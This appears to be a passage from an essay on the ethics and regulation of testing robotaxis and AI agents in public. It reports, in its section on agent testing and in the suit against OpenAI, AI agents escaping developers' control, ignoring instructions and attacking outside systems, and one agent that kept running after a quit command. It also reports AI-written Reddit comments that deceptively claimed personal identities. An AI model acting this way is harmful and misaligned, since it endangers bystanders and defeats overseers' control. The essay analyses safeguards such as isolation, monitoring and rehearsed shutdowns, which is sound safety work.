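times as probable if the car is the dangerous one as if it is the safer one. An injury at 50,000 miles gives a ratio of 6.4, which favours the dangerous car. A first injury at 500,000 miles gives 0.11, so the record favours the safer car by nine to one. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that uses this ratio directly. The tester ends the test when the ratio rises above one limit, accepts the system when it falls below another, and otherwise keeps testing.

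These calculations count every injury equally. A developer might reasonably continue testing after two sprained wrists but stop after one fractured skull. It could also exclude injuries that its car did nothing to cause, since other drivers hit robotaxis far more often than robotaxis hit them. But someone then has to judge what caused each injury, and the developer benefits if its car isn't blamed. Cruise's car looked much less at fault before regulators learned that it had dragged the woman it hit.

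Testers can better avoid this trade-off by counting near misses and stopping the test before anyone gets hurt. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every injury. In the first 10,000 miles, the dangerous car would have five near misses on average and the safer car 0.5. A rule that pauses the test at the third near miss would stop the dangerous car 88% of the time in that first stage and the safer car 1% of the time. The expected number of injuries in the stage would be at most 0.1.

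Near misses can warn of injuries only if both have the same causes. Uber's incident log, for example, contained no sign of the Tempe crash. Someone also has to add up the near misses, as Avride eventually did before its recall.

A pause also disrupts a test much less than ending it permanently. If engineers can investigate an injury in a few weeks and resume, a strict rule for pausing is easier to accept, even when it stops a safe car.

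Fixing the rule in advance matters because testers otherwise have to choose one under pressure. Two of the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed said they rely partly on experience when they aren't sure they have tested enough, and two said time and resources affect how much they test. A company that waits until after an accident to choose a rule can easily find a reason to think another accident is unlikely.

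### How well people keep watch

Backups reduce the share of failures that nobody catches. The most common backup is a safety driver, whose attention usually declines when nothing happens for a long time.

In a classic experiment, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way. Driving is more varied than watching a dial, so the figures don't transfer directly to safety drivers, but they suggest that Uber's later limit of four hours in the driver's seat was still generous.

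A consistently reliable system can make the people monitoring it less likely to catch its faults. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do a simple flying task while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about four-fifths of the faults the automation missed when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. Safety drivers increasingly face constant reliability as a driving system improves. Trainers can counter the resulting complacency by staging faults on a closed track, but they can't safely do so among bystanders.

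Cameras that monitor a driver's gaze can solve part of the problem. An alarm after two or three seconds would have interrupted the Tempe driver's last look down, which lasted five seconds. But drivers can also fail to avoid a danger they are looking at. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drove into the object while looking at it. Telling participants about the system's limits didn't prevent this. Many of them apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

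Professional safety drivers know their job is to expect errors, so they may do better than these participants. But a developer still can't tell from a gaze camera whether a driver is ready to act.

### Adding a second backup

A second operator helps less if both people stop paying attention at the same time, as they may on a long, quiet shift. It may help to give the second person a separate task, such as watching the software's planned path on a screen, because they can spot an error in the plan before the car follows it.

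Independent emergency braking doesn't rely on the driver's attention. In a study of real crashes, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino (2022) found that cars with automatic braking that detects pedestrians hit about a quarter fewer pedestrians than cars without it. Cicchino found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. The overall effect is much smaller than Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash would suggest. A developer should therefore keep such a system on but not count on it to replace an attentive driver.

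Remote staff are too slow to prevent most collisions. A car at 25 mph covers 11 metres a second, and Cruise's staff needed nearly five seconds to connect after the impact. They can prevent further harm if the car stays still until they have looked at the scene. But a waiting car can block traffic or an ambulance, and a remote worker can misjudge the scene, as one at Waymo did when asked about the school bus.

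An intervention by a second operator or an emergency brake ends the observation early, just as a safety driver's takeover does. A developer can continue the encounter in simulation, but the result is only as good as the simulator. The developer loses the most information in the most dangerous encounters, which it most needs to understand. Gaze cameras don't interrupt the observation, because they change only the driver's behaviour.

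### Testing AI agents after the 2026 incidents

Shadow mode suits systems that give one answer at a time. An AI agent needs the result of each step before it can choose the next, so a tester who blocks its actions has to make up the results, as OpenAI does when it simulates an agent's tools. Testers who want real results have to let the agent act while limiting what its actions can affect.

The UK AI Security Institute paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests after its agents targeted outsiders in July 2026. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made three promised changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Each change reduces a different factor in the expected harm.

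| Change | What it reduces | What it can cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower internet access | Exposure | The agent may lack tools that a human attacker could download |
| Live monitoring that can block actions | The share of failures nobody catches | A blocked run doesn't show what the agent would have done next |
| Checks that tasks have a solution | Failures per run | The test no longer shows how the agent handles an impossible task |

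UK AISI now requires staff to justify any internet access in a cybersecurity test, where open access used to be standard. It already restricted access in its other tests. Testers can supply tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent would have chosen. If the agent then fails, they can't be sure that it lacks the ability.

Live monitoring has to be fast enough to stop an action before it does harm. A monitor that only flags problems for later review would help investigators more than bystanders. In July, the institute's first alert came three days too late to prevent harm.

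Testers still need some impossible tasks, because users sometimes assign them. Testers can run these tasks in a sealed network, where the agent can't reach anyone outside.

Official guidance published in 2026 recommends similar precautions. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advised organisations not to give AI agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use several layers of defence and continuous monitoring. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, deals specifically with tests. It recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limiting the agent's permissions, giving it passwords and keys that soon expire, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Early expiry limits the severity of any harm because the agent can misuse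 a password or key only for a short time.

Rehearsing a shutdown may sound like a formality, but in one of Anthropic's incidents a faulty quit command kept the agent running.

The Australian guidance also warns against relying only on instructions to the agent or on safeguards built into the model. Clearer instructions helped with GPT-6 Astra, but it still acted maliciously against outsiders in 0.4% of runs on a simulated internet. At that rate, about 40 of every 10,000 runs on the real internet would include such an attack. A network that blocks the agent from reaching outside systems protects outsiders even when the agent ignores its instructions.

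Staged release can work well for agents, because their failures in these incidents were much more common than injuries on the road. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs at the UK institute. If staff had done a random ten of those runs first and reviewed them before continuing, they would have had about a 93% chance of seeing the problem. The true chance may have been lower, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Reviewing a first batch takes time but doesn't make the test less realistic.

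A small first batch of agents can't reveal behaviour that appears only when many run together, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that intends to run thousands of agents together has to increase the number gradually, check for new behaviour at each stage, and keep the whole group isolated from outsiders until the last check is complete.

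## Consent, liability and the rules for testing in public

Safeguards reduce the risk to bystanders but do not eliminate it, and testers rarely ask bystanders whether they accept the remaining risk. In 2018 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, complained in Automotive Testing Technology International that developers were using public highways as "private laboratories". Whether this testing wrongs the people on those roads depends partly on who can agree to the risk on their behalf and what they get in return.

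### The argument that field tests wrong bystanders

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) evaluates road tests of automated cars against the Belmont Report, the statement of principles behind US research-ethics rules. One principle is respect for persons, which normally means that people join research voluntarily and know what it involves. A pedestrian crossing in front of a test car can't agree to the risk beforehand, as a passenger can.

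The report's principle of justice calls for dividing burdens and benefits fairly, but people near the cars carry the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge. The remaining principle, beneficence, requires researchers to keep risks low and to go ahead only if the benefits outweigh them. Goedicke and colleagues argue that companies make testing more dangerous than necessary by keeping their findings to themselves, because each rival must discover the same hazards on the road. They want companies to share test data through a trusted body, partly as compensation to the public. Sharing could make the next company's tests safer, but it would not help people whom test cars have already hit.

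A bystander who will be crossing roads for another forty years may benefit a great deal if testing makes cars safer. But the benefit is uncertain and comes later, and people who never went near a test car will share it equally.

### Ordinary driving imposes risk too

If it were always wrong to put people at risk without their consent, nobody could drive. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026) points out that every driver imposes a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian they pass. If everyone could veto risks to themselves, the vetoes could conflict. In Steel's example, driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour both had a veto, neither option would be allowed.

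This defeats a general right to refuse risk, but it doesn't make every road test acceptable. Licensed drivers have passed a driving test, and insurers know fairly well how often they crash, whereas a developer runs a road test partly because nobody knows how often its car will crash. The closest everyday parallel is a learner driver, whom most countries allow on the road with an experienced person in the next seat. That parallel supports road tests with an attentive safety driver, but it offers little support for tests in which the company has stopped checking whether the driver is paying attention.

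*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016) argues that, under plausible conditions, choosing to drive instead of riding in an automated car would become as wrong as driving drunk. It says a ban on selling new conventional cars would then also be justified, for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination. This argument gives developers a good reason to find out whether automated cars are safer, but it can't justify exposing people to a particular car before anyone knows whether that car is safer.

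### Consent through elected governments

Steel thinks a community can consent through its government even though its members can't each have a veto. In a democracy, researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission, because voters can change the law. Consulting local people may improve the research, but researchers don't usually need further permission from them.

The rules for research in emergency medicine are a more demanding model. Doctors sometimes need to test treatments on unconscious patients, who can't consent. US rules allow this if an ethics board approves the study and the researchers consult the local community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by public authorities can play a similar role for road tests if the authorities are well informed.

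Regulators have not always known enough about tests on public roads to meaningfully consent to them. When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test, so no official had examined how Uber kept its safety drivers attentive. Cruise had permits from California but did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

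State and city governments can also disagree about public testing. In August 2023 California's utilities commission, whose members the governor appoints, allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid robotaxi services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The state had the legal authority to do this, but city residents faced the extra traffic.

Steel's reply is weakest for AI agents. An agent run from one country can attack a computer in another, and that computer's owner has no vote in the tester's country. No legislature had considered whether to let companies run tens of thousands of agents that might reach outsiders. US research rules have a similar gap because, as Steel notes, they set no specific limit on risks to people outside a study. The lack of a limit is hard to interpret as a public decision to accept any level of risk.

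Some ethicists have proposed a stricter standard, that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero. Steel quotes it from a report on studies that would have infected volunteers with the Zika virus. Road tests can't meet this standard, because any car in traffic can hit someone, but most tests of AI agents can if the tester isolates the network. Testers who leave it open therefore have a weaker excuse for putting third parties at risk.

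### The lives that delay could cost

The strongest argument against strict limits on field tests is that they also cause deaths, by keeping safer cars off the road. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the best-known estimate of the deaths caused by delay. It compares allowing automated cars on sale once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

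| | Early sale | Delayed sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before launch |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives, or an average of 26,000 for each of the 20 years of delay. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve, how much people would drive, and how safe conventional cars would become. Early sale saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early sale also did better than a middle policy of waiting until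 the cars are 75% safer.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that even releasing cars that are not yet as safe as the average driver might save lives overall, if wide use made them improve faster. The harm from a mistake could be small at first. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over a billion miles. A car 10% more dangerous would cause about one more, which seems a small loss compared with 26,000 lives a year.

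### What the estimate leaves open

These figures are conditional. RAND explains that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and instead calculates the deaths that follow from the user's own assumptions. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

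The cars also improve at fairly similar speeds in the two scenarios, becoming about 90% safer by 2035 with early sale and by 2040 without it. Most of the 520,000 lives saved must therefore come from starting the slow replacement of human-driven cars earlier. This supports selling cars that are already safer, but is much less relevant to how to test cars whose safety is unknown.

Nobody could have known in 2020 that an automated car was 10% safer than a human driver. By the method in RAND's earlier report on test mileage, cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving a 10% reduction in deaths. At its recent pace, Waymo would need some 250 years to drive that far. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes this one of its main objections. Proving a 10% reduction in injuries would take only about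 720 million miles because injuries are more common, but Koopman and Widen doubt that injury rates reliably predict deaths. A faulty software update, for instance, could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdrew it. Kalra herself called measuring the cars' safety before wide use an unsolved problem.

Waymo's record weakens the assumption that developers need to sell cars widely to make them much safer. Its fairly small fleet achieved its large reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Other companies may not be able to match this, and Waymo might have improved faster with more cars.

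Zipper argues that robotaxis may lead people to travel more by making driving more pleasant, in which case deaths per person would fall less than deaths per mile. If cars were 10% safer per mile and people travelled 12% further, deaths would rise by 0.8% (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008). Kalra and Groves allow for changes in how much people drive, but users of their model have to supply the number.

Even a real fall in total deaths can leave some people worse off. Koopman and Widen quote the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They describe early deployment as a similar transfer, in which today's road users bear risk for the benefit of future ones. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a car's improved emergency braking hides the added danger of its automated driving. The safest choice would then be to keep the emergency braking and turn off the automated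 driving.

Kalra and Groves accept that a backlash against even a relatively safe self-driving car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. Kalra concluded that the right safety standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

The harm from delay matters most for rules that would keep a proven car off the road for years. Many protections for bystanders take far less time, so the 26,000 lives a year are no reason to omit them. Uber made its main safety changes within nine months of the Tempe crash, and it could have made them beforehand for little more than the cost of extra staff and some engineering.

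### Why research ethics rules miss bystanders

University and hospital researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before experimenting on people, but developers of cars and AI agents mostly don't. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and most road testing is private.

Extending the rule to companies would not be enough to protect bystanders, because the rule covers *human subjects*, the people researchers study. Goedicke and colleagues think a pedestrian near a test car may or may not count as one. The car does record pedestrians, and the rule's definition includes people whose surroundings a researcher manipulates to obtain information about them. Someone an AI agent harms by accident would have a weaker claim to be a human subject.

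Medical researchers have faced the same gap. In some HIV studies, participants stop taking their medicine, which can make them infectious to their partners. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects the idea of counting partners as participants so that the rules would protect them, because nobody is studying them, and recommends protecting them in other ways. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal regulations mention a duty to minimise risks only to research subjects. Some writers therefore question whether ethics boards should consider anyone else, while others hold that researchers have a duty to avoid foreseeable harm to anyone.

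The narrow scope makes some sense, because these rules grew out of researchers' abuse of the patients and prisoners they studied, and other laws already cover injuries to strangers. But those laws mostly apply after someone is hurt, whereas an ethics board can refuse permission before a test begins.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people without their knowledge, even though the researchers had an ethics committee and the people were clearly subjects. Nobody faced physical danger.

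The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the experimenters used more than 30 accounts to post over 1,500 AI-written comments. For some comments, one model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The system then generated 16 possible replies, had another model pick the most persuasive in a knockout contest, and posted the winner after a random delay.

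Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, that the software could not have had. iAfrica reports that the researchers who ran the experiment also falsely told the models that users had "provided informed consent". It also reports that a draft of the findings found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, based on how often users marked their view as changed.

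The researchers defended the deception by arguing that prior consent was impractical. The argument has some merit, because users who knew that some replies came from AI would have read every reply differently. The research question also matters, because anyone planning to manipulate a forum could do the same thing in secret. But Jaidka and Ahmed cite a controlled alternative, a randomised trial in which people who had joined a study debated a personalised language model, which changed their views more than human opponents did. The Reddit experiment could add evidence from a natural setting, but only by denying users the choice of whether to take part.

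The ethics committee had told the researchers that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better and inform participants as much as possible, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee's advice was not legally binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April 2025.

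Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval, though it had warned the lead researcher. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Withholding the results denies the researchers a reward for ignoring consent, but it also means that the intrusion on users brought very little public benefit. A committee with the power to stop the study could have prevented the need to choose between publishing the results and withholding them.

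### Who answered for Tempe

Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charge. The county attorney who reviewed the case announced in March 2019 that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

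It is easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a company's staffing, software and supervision together amounted to a crime. The driver also broke the rules of her job. But punishing only her gives a company little reason to change the conditions that made her inattention likely and deadly.

### What Cruise paid for

Regulators penalised Cruise mainly for incomplete and false reporting. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, fined it $1.5 million in 2024 for incomplete crash reports. Later that year Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine to defer prosecution. California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500. The three penalties totalled about $2.1 million. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was worth roughly $10 million, according to Zipper.

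California's suspension of Cruise's permits probably hurt the company far more than the fines did, because it stopped the service in its largest market. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

Developers may conclude that they will be punished more for hiding a failure than for the failure itself. That gives them a useful incentive to report failures, since regulators depend on companies for most of their information. But a company that reported everything promptly could have run the same software and faced much smaller penalties.

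### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) sets out two claims. The first is that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interference with rights the public shares, by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The second is that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. The case doesn't depend on proving that any particular person was harmed.

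Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the July attack, and failed to follow its own policies. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

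OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Agents from other developers did attack outsiders during tests, so its first point is largely true. That point would be a weak defence if the state can prove that OpenAI ignored warnings or misled the public. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

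The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the company to surrender profits from the alleged violations, and he wants a court order requiring it to change how it tests.

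The nuisance claim could matter most for future tests. If it succeeds, a developer could be liable for exposing the public to danger even if no one is hurt. Bystanders might choose a similar standard for themselves, but a court would be setting it after the event, without listing what a careful tester must do.

### Safety cases

Before a test, regulators can ask the developer for a *safety case*, which Koopman (2023) describes as a transparent argument based on evidence. The developer starts with a claim, for example that the test will not make a road more dangerous, and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. The developer then gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why together they are enough to support the main one.

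A safety case for Uber's tests would have had to include the claim that safety drivers notice a pedestrian in time. A reviewer who asked for evidence could have discovered how rarely Uber checked on its drivers, and could also have asked what would stop the car if one of them looked away.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. The document can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of, and a regulator without its own engineers may approve a persuasive safety case for a dangerous car. An independent reviewer therefore has to look for gaps, with enough time and access to find them.

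### What testers must show and who can stop them

Governments differ in how much they ask for before exposure begins.

| Rules | What the company must show first | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| California, automated cars | Trained test drivers, earlier controlled tests and $5 million of insurance or similar cover; without a driver, also a remote link and a plan for dealing with police | The state's vehicle department |
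| US federal government | Compliance with ordinary vehicle standards, which manufacturers certify themselves | NHTSA, mainly through recalls |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A test plan, participants' informed consent, and decisions that staff can reverse | National authorities |
| UN regulation, automated cars | A safety case, an audit of the company, and track and road results | The national authority that approved the car |
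| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | That the car drives as safely as a careful and competent person | The transport secretary |
| China, driver assistance | Adequate testing, and official clearance for software updates | The industry ministry and the market regulator |

California's permits and the EU's conditions apply to tests, while the UN and British approvals apply mainly to cars that are ready for use.

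### The United States after Tempe

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. A company testing without a driver has to notify the local authorities but doesn't need their agreement. The state's rules have also required companies to report crashes within 10 days and to report each year how often people had to take over. The state's vehicle department can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise. In 2025 the department drafted tougher rules that included a safety case and a minimum test mileage at each stage. The mileage gives officials a record to examine, but it is a weak condition by itself, as it is in any staged release.

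After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended federal and state checks before testing. It asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every developer and judge whether the safeguards were adequate, including the monitoring of safety drivers. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for inattentive safety drivers and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state vehicle officials to encourage other states to do the same.

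NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. In 2021 it began to require crash reports. The public has learned much more about automated cars from these reports, but they arrive after the crash. Arizona passed a law the same year requiring companies that want to run driverless cars to submit a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that their cars meet certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely if the system fails. The law did not create the expert review that the NTSB had wanted.

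Federal regulators can start investigating whether a car is legal after passengers and other road users have already been exposed to it. Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal, in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day into whether the car complied with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The investigation doesn't mean that the car is unsafe.

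### Whose consent counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on consent. Article 60 covers tests in real conditions of AI for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority, and in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. Police, however, can test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided the test doesn't harm the people involved. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. The authority can inspect without warning and end the test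 itself.

Only participants have to consent, though, so bystanders affected by a test have no say. Reversing a system's decision can correct a mistake about a benefit, but it can't undo a collision. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to extend real-world testing to AI in more kinds of regulated product and postpone many of the Act's other high-risk rules. The extension would bring more tests under these conditions, but it would not by itself give bystanders a say.

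### Approving cars in Britain and under UN rules

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 combines track and road tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its cars in use and report problems. This combination is sensible because any single test has weaknesses. But the regulation governs the approval of finished cars, and each country still decides when a prototype may use its roads. The United States does not use the UN's approval system.

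The standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is stricter than the average driver in most crash statistics. The full system is due in the second half of 2027, but the government brought forward small passenger pilots to 2026. Taxi-like pilots need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives the affected city more power than San Francisco had. Tests with a safety driver were already legal. Under government guidance, the companies running them should write a safety case and publish a version of it.

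The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This is meant to deter omissions like Cruise's. A regulator that relies on a company's own safety case needs a penalty like this, because the company knows far more about its car than anyone else does.

### Customers as testers in China

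Chinese carmakers had been inviting thousands of customers to try unfinished driver-assistance features, which steer and brake but leave the driver responsible, and using the results to improve the software. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The following month China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop such public trials, test features adequately before release, and obtain clearance before sending software updates to customers' cars. It also barred them from advertising the features as "autonomous driving".

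Customers agree to join such a trial, although advertising may have misled them about what it involves, but the drivers around them have not agreed to take part. The ministry's limits protect both groups and apply to software updates, which can change how thousands of cars behave overnight. Such an update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. However, waiting for clearance could also delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault, so regulators need a faster route for urgent repairs.

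### Few rules for tests of AI agents

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to get permission before running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's rules on real-world tests cover listed uses such as hiring, but not cybersecurity tests of general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but not to seek approval for tests.

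In September 2026, 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to introduce mandatory federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations with direct access to companies' records. Requiring a permit for every test would be impractical because developers run thousands of tests, most of them in sealed networks where they endanger nobody. A narrower rule could apply only when an agent with dangerous abilities can reach the internet. Before such a test, the developer would have to show what the agent can reach, who will watch it and how they would shut it down.
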